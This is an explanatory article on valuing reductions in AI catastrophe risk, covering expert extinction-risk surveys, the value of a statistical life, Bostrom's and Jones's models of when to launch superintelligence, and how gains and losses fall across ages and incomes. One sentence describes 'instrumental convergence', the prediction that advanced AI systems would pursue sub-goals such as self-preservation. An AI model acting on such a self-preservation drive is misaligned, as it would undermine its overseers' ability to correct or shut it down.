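# Valuing AI Risk Reduction Across Ages, Groups and Generations

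## What is being valued, and for whom

Valuing AI risk reduction means estimating what it is worth to make a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less likely. Such a catastrophe could kill most or all of the people alive, and measures against it include safety research, outside audits, security rules and delays in releasing powerful systems. Governments already make this kind of estimate for car safety, and economists have begun to apply the method to AI. Applying it takes some care because a measure against an AI catastrophe protects everybody at once, but the years of life it saves and the money it costs are spread unevenly across young and old, rich and poor, and people who do not exist yet.

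Such a measure changes a probability. Suppose an event that would kill everyone has a 2.0% chance of happening over the next ten years, and a measure lowers that chance to 1.9%. Each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000, and that reduction is the benefit. No one can identify the people the measure saves. There was a 98% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened even without it, so after ten years a country that paid for the measure will probably look much like one that did not, only a little poorer. Road-safety officials can check their forecasts against the number of deaths, but there is no comparable count for this kind of catastrophe, so the valuation depends heavily on poor estimates of probability.

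### How likely a catastrophe is

Some of the most quoted estimates of AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the next round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

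The researchers disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the December 2024 answers had a 25th percentile of 1%, a 75th percentile of 25%, and a maximum of 100%.

The sample could bias the figures in either direction. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about a tenth of the recipients replied, so the figures are too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer. They could also be too low. Portfolio reports the survey team's view that it probably under-sampled people at the leading AI companies, who may worry more than the rest, because those companies now publish less in the places where the team looked for names. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four different questions about outcomes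 like extinction got similar answers that year, with a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This addresses the suspicion that the wording of one question produced the result. It does less to address the concern that asking about extinction by AI at all makes it seem like a real possibility, since all four questions share that subject.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports lower near-term estimates than AI Impacts, but it surveyed a different panel and asked a different question. In May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks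 by 2030, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. The Institute's question includes events far short of extinction but excludes a world in which everyone lives on under the permanent control of machines, which AI Impacts counts.

The probabilities are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lowered further. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 international experts in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a severe series of cyberattacks might cause that loss without killing anyone, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

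Individual experts have also put numbers on the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on keeping AI systems to human intentions) at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he sees a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. This is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he considers the risk from today's models low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics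 professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the risk low, and a third group declined to estimate it because too little is known.

That third group has a point, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no deadline, that they mean different things by "doom", and that their answers vary with their assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Sceptics go further in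 Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that nobody could prove or disprove such claims, and Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI-designed plague would be practical to make.

Asking which experts know the subject best doesn't help much either. In his survey of 111 AI experts, Field found that those least worried about catastrophe were also least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Only 21% of the whole group had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Unfamiliarity with these ideas may make people less worried, but it is just as possible that people who were already worried read the literature. Agreement among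 language models doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Since such models learn from what people write, this narrow spread seems more likely to reflect published figures than to be a new measurement.

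The benefit of a measure is the amount by which it reduces the risk, and that usually depends on how high the risk was to begin with. A measure that removes one hundredth of the risk is a cut of 1 in 10,000 for a researcher who puts the risk at 1%, and 25 in 10,000 for a colleague who puts it at 25%. They therefore disagree twenty-five-fold about the benefit before assigning it a monetary value.

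There is little direct evidence of how far safeguards would reduce the risk. When the Delphi experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. This comparison at least addresses the right quantity, but a count of risks above a threshold treats a fall from 11% to 9% the same as a fall from 40% to 1%. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to trigger protective mandates before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A forecast that is low because it assumes such protection is not a reason to avoid paying for it.

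### Putting money on a small change in risk

A person's willingness to pay is the most money they would give up for a benefit, here a small reduction in the chance of dying. Someone who is as happy with $60,000 and a 3 in 1,000 risk of death as with $50,000 and a 2 in 1,000 risk has a willingness to pay of $10,000 for a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is that willingness to pay divided by the size of the cut: $10,000 ÷ 0.001 = $10 million. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics reaches the same figure with a group example. If 100,000 people each paid $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death among them. US government agencies use a figure of around $10 million, sometimes more. The newsletter applies the $10 million figure to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion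 a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life saved, well below the $10 million benefit.

The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people. A VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price of any known person's life. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows, when the money is paid, whose it will be. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death has a VSL of $10 million, but they usually could not find $10 million to escape certain death, and would very likely refuse $10 million to accept it.

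For the same reason, the VSL becomes less reliable as the change in risk grows. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death is valued at $1 million per person, which most people do not have. Even for a 1% risk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. The VSL is more reliable for a measure that reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, even when the remaining risk is large.

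A value per life-year puts a money value on each expected year of life that a cut in risk saves. With an illustrative value of $250,000 per year, a cut of 1 in 1,000 in the risk of death for someone with 40 years left is worth 0.001 × 40 × $250,000 = $10,000, the same as under a VSL of $10 million. For someone with ten years left, the cut is worth $2,500, while the same VSL would still value it at $10,000.

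A public good is a benefit that one person's use does not reduce and from which nobody can be excluded. Suppose a street lamp costs $900 and three households value it at $500, $300 and $200. Its total value is $500 + $300 + $200 = $1,000, so it should be installed, although no household would buy it alone. Protection from an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone is also a public good, because protecting one citizen does not reduce the protection of another, and no government could withhold it from people who had not paid.

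### Adding up, or deciding together

There are two broad ways to decide how much protection to buy, based on either individual or population preferences. The first adds up the amounts each person would choose or pay for on their own account. The second uses judgements about what the group as a whole should do, which the group can reach by voting, citizen surveys, deliberation or an ethical rule. The central question is which approach should settle the decision, since they can give different answers even when the same people supply both kinds of preference.

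Adding up what people would pay for their own safety can give a different result from a vote on policy, and age and income are two reasons why. A woman of 75 might pay a good deal for her own safety and still vote for a policy that puts the young first. If a banker would pay five times what a cleaner would for the same cut in risk, the banker's safety counts five times as much in the sum, but each has one vote in a referendum.

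Adding up what individuals would pay to reduce their own risk may miss what a group cares about in a shared catastrophe. In a country of 100 million, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death that strikes people separately will kill about 100,000 of them. If the same risk strikes everyone together, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is the same, and people who consider only their own danger have no reason to pay more to remove one risk than the other. But the group might well think the shared risk is much worse, because it could leave no survivors. People not yet born cannot pay, so a sum of individual amounts counts them only as far as living people would give up money for their sake, whereas a group deciding together can give them a weight of their own.

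### A country of 100 million

An invented example shows which of these choices matter. A country has 100 million people in three age groups and is considering two measures. The first, a safety programme, cuts everyone's ten-year risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and costs $10,500 a head, or $1.05 trillion in all. The second, slower deployment of powerful AI systems, reduces AI risk by the same amount but delays the medical advances those systems would bring, a trade-off the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled. The table gives the change in each person's chance of surviving the ten years, after accounting for the delay in medical advances.

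| Age now | People | Years of life left | Safety programme (per 1,000) | Slower deployment (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 million | 55 | +1 | +1 |
| 50 | 40 million | 30 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 75 | 20 million | 12 | +1 | −4 |

The last column subtracts each group's loss from the delay from its gain from the lower AI risk. Everyone gains 1 per 1,000 from the lower risk. From the delay, the 25-year-olds lose nothing, the 50-year-olds lose 0.5 per 1,000, and the 75-year-olds, who have the least time to wait for new treatments, lose 5 per 1,000.

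The natural first step is to value the safety programme at a uniform VSL of $10 million, regardless of age or income. Each person's risk reduction is then worth 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000, and the programme is worth 100 million × $10,000 = $1.0 trillion. It costs $1.05 trillion, or $500 per person more than it is worth, so it fails the cost-benefit test. It would pass at any VSL above $10.5 million.

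Later steps will change this result. The calculation so far assigns the same value to a 75-year-old with 12 years left as to a 25-year-old with 55, and counts the loss of the whole country as no worse than 100 million separate deaths. It also leaves out what citizens would pay for one another's safety and everyone not yet born. Because the margin is under 5%, a modest change in any one of these could reverse the conclusion.

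## Working out how the risks and benefits fall by age and group

In the example country, slower deployment lowers citizens' average chance of surviving the next ten years by 0.2 per 1,000, yet 80 million of the 100 million citizens gain from it. Anyone valuing such a measure therefore needs a table of its effects on each group before averaging them.

### Building the table

The analyst first sets a baseline, which is what would happen to each group over the same ten years without the measure. Each row then needs four entries: the change in the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, the change in the risk of dying from diseases that AI might help cure, the change in income, and the group's share of the cost. It helps to keep deaths and money separate at this stage, because converting one into the other requires a value for risk reduction, which is a separate point of disagreement.

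The table below shows the two mortality entries for slower deployment. The first three columns of figures are changes in the chance of survival per 1,000 people.

| Age now | Lower AI risk | Delayed medicine | Net | Change in expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +40,000 |
| 50 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +20,000 |
| 75 | +1 | −5 | −4 | −80,000 |

Slower deployment prevents 100,000 expected deaths from AI and adds 120,000 from delayed treatment, 100,000 of them among the 75-year-olds. The net result is 20,000 more deaths.

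Grouping people by age alone may be too coarse. For example, a 50-year-old with heart failure belongs nearer the bottom row than the middle one. A group is worth splitting when some of its members gain and others lose.

The costs also need to be broken down by age and group. The safety programme costs $1.05 trillion however the government raises the money, but charging everyone $10,500 is only one way to share that cost. If the government exempted the 75-year-olds, everyone else would pay $13,125. If it borrowed the money, much of the cost would fall on the young and on taxpayers not yet born. Slower deployment requires no comparable spending, but it postpones whatever economic growth the new systems would bring. The delay reduces the income of the systems' owners and users, and gives workers whom the systems would replace a little more time in their jobs.

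### Bostrom's case for launching

The medical column can outweigh all the others, and Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on it. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing but could also kill everyone. About 170,000 people die every day, and without medical advances like these, everyone now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

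He adopts a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. His models count only people alive today, so they exclude the loss of later generations. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Suppose a person can expect *L*₀ more years of life without superintelligence and *L*₁ more years after a successful launch. The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Expected life after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × *L*₁, which is greater than *L*₀ when

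*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁ he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 more years on average. On these assumptions, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below the threshold of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

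He also tries a much smaller gain of 20 years, which gives a threshold of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each year of it would count double and the threshold would rise to 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

### The rule at 25, 50 and 75

Few people have exactly 40 years left to live. The thresholds below are calculated from Bostrom's rule, using the ages in the example country, but he did not publish them himself.

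| Age now | Years left without superintelligence | Threshold with 20 extra years | Threshold with 1,400 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | 27% | 96% |
| 50 | 30 | 40% | 98% |
| 75 | 12 | 62.5% | 99% |

For example, the 75-year-old has 12 years left and would have 32 with a 20-year gain, so the break-even extinction risk is 1 − 12/32 = 62.5%. All three people would gain the same 20 years if the launch went well, but the youngest would lose 55 years to extinction and the oldest only 12. At an extinction risk of 50%, launching would raise the 75-year-old's life expectancy and lower the other two's.

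If people could live 1,400 years, the differences between ages almost disappear, because even 55 years is little to risk for so large a gain. The assumption about medicine therefore matters much more than the person's age. Assuming a 1,400-year life instead of a 20-year gain raises the 25-year-old's threshold by 69 percentage points, while being 50 years older raises it by at most 36.

### How long to wait

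A government or company could also launch later, when the technology is safer, so the choice isn't only between now and never. Bostrom's next model includes this option. In it, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die of other causes.

Suppose the risk at launch is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then removes about 2 percentage points of risk. It also exposes the average person in the model to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and so of missing an 80% chance of a very long life. That costs about 2 points as well, so waiting is barely worthwhile. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

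(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With a tenth of the risk removed each year, *r* is 0.105 and the answer is about 19%. A risk of 20% gets there in eight months and a risk of 50% in a little over nine years.

The best delay first rises and then falls as safety work speeds up. Starting from a 50% risk, it is best to launch at once if progress is 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. At 10% a year the best delay is 9.4 years, and at 90% it is 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. However, if a launch is almost certain to be fatal and safety work hardly reduces that risk, it is best never to launch.

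Bostrom then adds discounting, which counts a year of life for less the further off it is. This favours waiting, because most of the benefit lies centuries away while the danger is immediate. He also considers a better quality of life after launch, which favours launching sooner. Finally, he allows for the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, which suggests they value a doubled life at less than twice as much. This makes gambling with one's present life less attractive.

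The table applies the formulas in his appendices to a risk that falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only, 1,400 after launch | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
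| Diminishing value of life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these changes produces a delay of several decades, which supports Bostrom's claim that the best waits are usually modest. But all four rows share an assumption that overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, whereas real death rates are low in youth and rise with age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.8% of the world's roughly 8 billion people each year. Using that rate in the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%. The right figure is somewhat higher than 6%, since today's population will age while it waits, but the best delay is still longer than the table shows.

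The best choice also varies much more with age when delay is possible than it does under the now-or-never rule. With the same formula, a 1,400-year prize and a 50% risk falling by a tenth a year, the best delay is about 12 years for the 25-year-old, 7 for the 50-year-old and 15 months for the 75-year-old. These are again calculations from Bostrom's model. They convert each person's remaining years into a constant death rate, which probably makes all three delays too short. The order is more reliable than the numbers. Almost any risk is worth taking for 1,400 years if the alternative is never, but when waiting is possible, age matters more because older people are more likely to die before the odds improve.

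In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety work speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can test it and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. The best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better still to let the deployment date depend on the results. The advice to hurry at the start depends heavily on the assumed period of very rapid progress, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no measurements.

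### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want it sooner

People therefore have conflicting interests in when the launch happens. The old and the seriously ill have the most to lose from waiting, because they may die before the treatments arrive. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it brings health and plenty. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than those who are secure and comfortable.

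Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, so the gap in average years left to live is smaller, but Bostrom says that it remains, which leaves their people less time to wait.

This claim is about narrow self-interest and doesn't predict how anyone would vote. A grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, and a sick man may think the risk is higher than the forecasters do. Bostrom also has views on the separate question of whether society should give extra weight to those with the shortest or hardest lives.

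The claim also assumes that the benefits reach everyone promptly. Bostrom's simple model gives the whole population a youthful death rate from the day superintelligence is launched. Yet he says that medical advances from AI systems just short of superintelligence would have to pass clinical trials and then take time to spread worldwide. If some of that delay remained after the launch, a 75-year-old with 12 years left would get little from a treatment that took 15 years to reach hospitals. A poor family would get nothing from a treatment it could not afford, but would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. The old and the poor might then have less reason to hurry than the middle-aged and well-off.

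### Wealth and longer life

Unlike Bostrom, whose models are mostly about years of life, the economist Charles Jones starts with money. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when society should accept some risk of extinction for faster growth. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

The answer depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists often measure this with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When gamma is 2, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

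Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. With gamma at 2, a typical American's present welfare is 6 on a scale where death is 0 and the maximum is 7. Infinite wealth would therefore raise the value of being alive by only one-sixth, so a person with these preferences would not accept a high risk of death to get it.

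In one of his models, each year that AI runs raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. With gamma at 1, it is best to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With gamma at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start, even with gamma at 1.

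A second model assumes a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and in one version it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which increases life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Gamma | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
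| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life make such a difference because their value does not level off as the value of extra consumption does. Apart from discounting, a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. When gamma is 2 and AI does not affect mortality, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk to only 7.1%.

So Jones and Bostrom agree on the main point, that a high risk of extinction is acceptable only if AI makes people live much longer. If AI mainly makes people richer, and gamma is 2 or more, only a small risk is worth taking.

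Jones's model also implies that poorer people would accept AI's risk for longer. With gamma at 2, his formula values a year of life at 2.5 times yearly consumption for someone who consumes half the US average, 6 times for someone at the average, and 13 times for someone at twice the average. In the model where AI adds 10% to consumption for a 1% yearly risk, running the AI is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below 10. The richest of the three would therefore refuse from the start, while the poorest would continue until their consumption had roughly tripled. These multiples are calculated from Jones's formula, and the comparison assumes that AI raises rich and poor people's consumption at the same rate.

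His first model also assumes that the economy does not grow unless the AI is running, which makes AI look better than it should. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends this model by allowing ordinary growth of 2% a year to continue without AI. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the AI is no longer worth starting. Most of the other results change only a little.

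Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in some others. It is worthwhile only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. He later found an error in his calculation of the ideal length of a pause, and with the corrected code, pausing is the better choice in some cases. He rightly advises against relying on any of these figures, but they show that the value of a short pause depends on how much safety work gets done during it.

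### Objections to the high thresholds

The assumed gain in longevity is the easiest part of Bostrom's argument to challenge. He calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure is conservative only if rejuvenation works, reaches everybody and keeps working for centuries, which nobody has shown it can do.

Multiplying the gain by its probability accounts for this doubt in his rule. For a person with 40 years left, a 10% chance of living 1,400 years instead adds 136 years on average, which lowers the threshold from 97% to 77%. A 1% chance lowers it to 25%. If the gain is only 20 extra years, a 10% chance gives a threshold below 5%. The threshold can therefore take almost any value, depending on what readers assume about future medicine.

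Another objection applies even if AI delivers the medicine Bostrom expects. In a footnote, he says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His rule then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. But it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse. It is therefore hard to see why the gamble should be acceptable if the plan is not.

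One reply is that deliberately killing people seems worse than letting a dangerous technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Another is that the plan leaves survivors and victims with very unequal fates, while the gamble treats everyone alike. Finally, Bostrom's rule only identifies when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable.

I find the last answer sound, but if a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, the 97% threshold should not guide a government's decision. The more cautious models have the same problem. A launch at a 19% risk means 19 million expected deaths in the example country, and a supporter still has to explain why the survivors' longer lives justify those deaths.

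In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström makes a broader attack. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish conclusions that look reckless and then disown them as mere results of a chosen perspective. He also complains that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He suggests that ordinary people would be baffled if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer 95% or even 1%. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent; he would want informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence.

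Häggström's point about preferences matters most for valuation, because willingness to pay starts from what people themselves would give up, while Bostrom calculates what would be good for them by assuming they want more and better years. Neither Häggström's guess about how ordinary people would answer nor Bostrom's assumption rests on survey evidence. Bostrom does acknowledge that stated preferences can differ from narrow self-interest. The demand for consent raises a different problem, since a majority of the young could use it to impose a delay that kills many of the old.

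Bostrom's defence is that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Among his reasons are that nobody controls the date of superintelligence and that a badly designed pause could push the work underground, into military programmes or into less careful countries. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

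That defence is fair for the simple model but less convincing for the paper as a whole, because its abstract claims that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" and it ends with a practical slogan. The models are most useful for identifying who loses from delay, and are much weaker as evidence on how much risk to take.

### Common errors

The comparison should include both the deaths and the medical progress that would happen without superintelligence. People often overlook the deaths and treat the status quo as free of risk. In the example country, an analyst who looked only at AI risk would credit slower deployment with saving 100,000 lives and miss the 120,000 deaths from delayed treatment. On medical progress, Bostrom notes that if effective anti-ageing treatments came from somewhere else, the best launch date could be much later, because waiting would be much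 safer.

Another error is to count a speculative medical gain as certain. Suppose the example's losses from delay were calculated as if the new treatments were certain to arrive on time, when the real chance is only 50%. The 75-year-olds' loss from delay then falls from 5 per 1,000 to 2.5, and the 50-year-olds' from 0.5 to 0.25. With these corrected figures, slower deployment saves 40,000 lives on balance instead of losing 20,000. It saves lives on balance whenever the chance of timely treatments is below about 83%. The 75-year-olds are still worse off unless that chance is below 20%, so the conflict between the generations can remain even when slower deployment saves lives overall.

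The third error is to treat everyone as the average person. If a launch carried a 30% risk of extinction and otherwise added 20 years to each life, average remaining life expectancy in the example country would rise from 36.4 years to 39.5. The 75-year-olds would gain 10.4 years and the 50-year-olds 5, but the 25-year-olds, who are 40 million of the country's 100 million people, would lose 2.5.

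## Measuring what people would pay for their own safety

The uniform VSL of $10 million also treats everyone as the average person. Economists estimate such figures either from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs or from surveys, and both methods suggest that willingness to pay for safety varies from person to person.

### Extra pay for dangerous jobs

If two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, the dangerous one has to pay more to attract workers. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives an example in which workers who face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death earn $600 a year more than workers who don't. The VSL is then $600 ÷ 0.0001 = $6 million.

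Jobs differ in many ways besides risk, so economists use regression to estimate how pay varies with risk among otherwise similar workers. Aldy and Viscusi did this for full-time American workers from 1993 to 2000 in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008). They matched pay data to official counts of deaths at work, broken down by industry and age, and adjusted for education, occupation, region, the risk of injury and several other factors.

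Among workers aged 35 to 44 in 2000, each extra annual death per 100,000 workers was associated with 0.36% higher pay. The published value of a statistical life (VSL) for this group, $9.66 million, implies an after-tax wage of about $13.40 an hour. The premium is therefore 0.0036 × $13.40 = 4.8 cents an hour, or about $96.50 over a 2,000-hour working year. Across 100,000 workers, that adds up to $9.65 million for one expected death, which matches the published VSL apart from rounding.

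This method relies on what people actually do, but workers respond to the danger they think they face, which may differ from the official statistics the analyst uses. Those who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people, which would make the estimate too low for the whole population. The results are also unstable. Aldy and Viscusi's VSL for workers aged 45 to 54 was $1.8 million with the 1993 data and $8.7 million with the 1999 data, and attitudes to death are unlikely to have changed that much in six years.

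Purchases of safety equipment provide similar evidence, but they often show only the minimum that buyers would pay. Someone who buys a $50 bicycle helmet must value the protection at $50 or more, but the purchase doesn't show how much more.

### Asking people what they would pay

Surveys can cover people without jobs and risks that have no market price. Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2004), in *Does the value of a statistical life vary with age and health*, surveyed 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, and 1,200 Americans, all aged 40 or over. They showed each person's risk of dying in the next ten years as red squares in a grid of 1,000, and turned some of them blue to show a reduction. They then asked whether the person would pay a given price every year for ten years for a product that cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000. They followed up with a higher price for people who said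 yes and a lower one for people who said no.

The smaller cut in risk is the same as the one the safety programme offers. Suppose a respondent would pay at most $500 a year for it. Ignoring interest, that is $5,000 over ten years. Dividing by the 0.001 reduction in risk gives a VSL of $5 million. The highest price on the American survey's list was $1,000 a year, or $10,000 in all, slightly less than the programme's cost of $10,500 per person.

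If the same respondent would also pay $500 a year for the larger cut, the VSL falls to $5,000 ÷ 0.005 = $1 million. In theory, willingness to pay for small risk cuts should be almost proportional to their size, so the larger cut should be worth nearly $2,500 a year. But stated amounts often rise much less than this, so an analyst can get a higher VSL by asking about a smaller cut.

*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009) reviews attempts to make the amounts people say they would pay proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Some researchers got nearly proportional answers by showing respondents arrays of dots and giving them practice in trading money for safety, but others who used dot arrays had less success. Respondents with higher cognitive ability also tended to give more proportional answers. This suggests that much of the problem is that people struggle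 with small probabilities, as they would in a survey about AI risk.

Another problem with surveys is that nobody has to hand over the money, and experiments suggest that people overstate what they would pay. To correct for this, researchers often keep only the answers of people who say they are certain. Estimates still vary widely. Andersson and Treich list VSL estimates from road safety of $150,000 to $36 million in 2005 prices. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Cropper, Krupnick and colleagues, 2002) reports a range of C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million from the Ontario survey alone.

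### Why the value changes over a lifetime

The amount people would pay for their own safety depends on how many years they have to lose and how much they need the money for other things. A VSL therefore may not fall with age, even though an older person has fewer years to lose.

Suppose a person with wealth *w* will survive the period with probability *p*. Call their welfare *u*(*w*) if they live and *v*(*w*) if they die, where *v* is whatever they gain from leaving money to others. A small increase *e* in the chance of survival raises their expected welfare by *e* × (*u* − *v*). Paying an amount *C* lowers it by about *C* × [*p* × *u*′ + (1 − *p*) × *v*′], where *u*′ and *v*′ are the welfare from one more dollar in life and at death. The most they would pay is the *C* that makes the gain equal the loss, so

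VSL = *C*/*e* = (*u* − *v*) / [*p* × *u*′ + (1 − *p*) × *v*′].

The numerator is the welfare a person would lose by dying, which shrinks as they have fewer years left. The denominator is how useful an extra dollar is to them, which is high when they have little money. A student with 55 years left may stand to lose a great deal of welfare but have very little money to spend on safety.

Jones's figures from the previous section illustrate this. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes $40,000 a year values a year of life at $240,000, or six times their yearly consumption. An extra dollar is four times as useful to someone who lives on $20,000 a year as it is to them. The table ignores discounting and compares two cases. In the first, everyone can borrow and save freely, so they consume $40,000 a year throughout life. In the second, the 25-year-old cannot borrow and lives on $20,000 a year now,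 but expects $40,000 a year soon.

| Age | Years left | VSL if the young can borrow | VSL if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | $13.2 million | $3.3 million |
| 50 | 30 | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| 75 | 12 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |

The VSL falls steadily with age in the first case but rises and then falls in the second, although the remaining years of life are the same in both.

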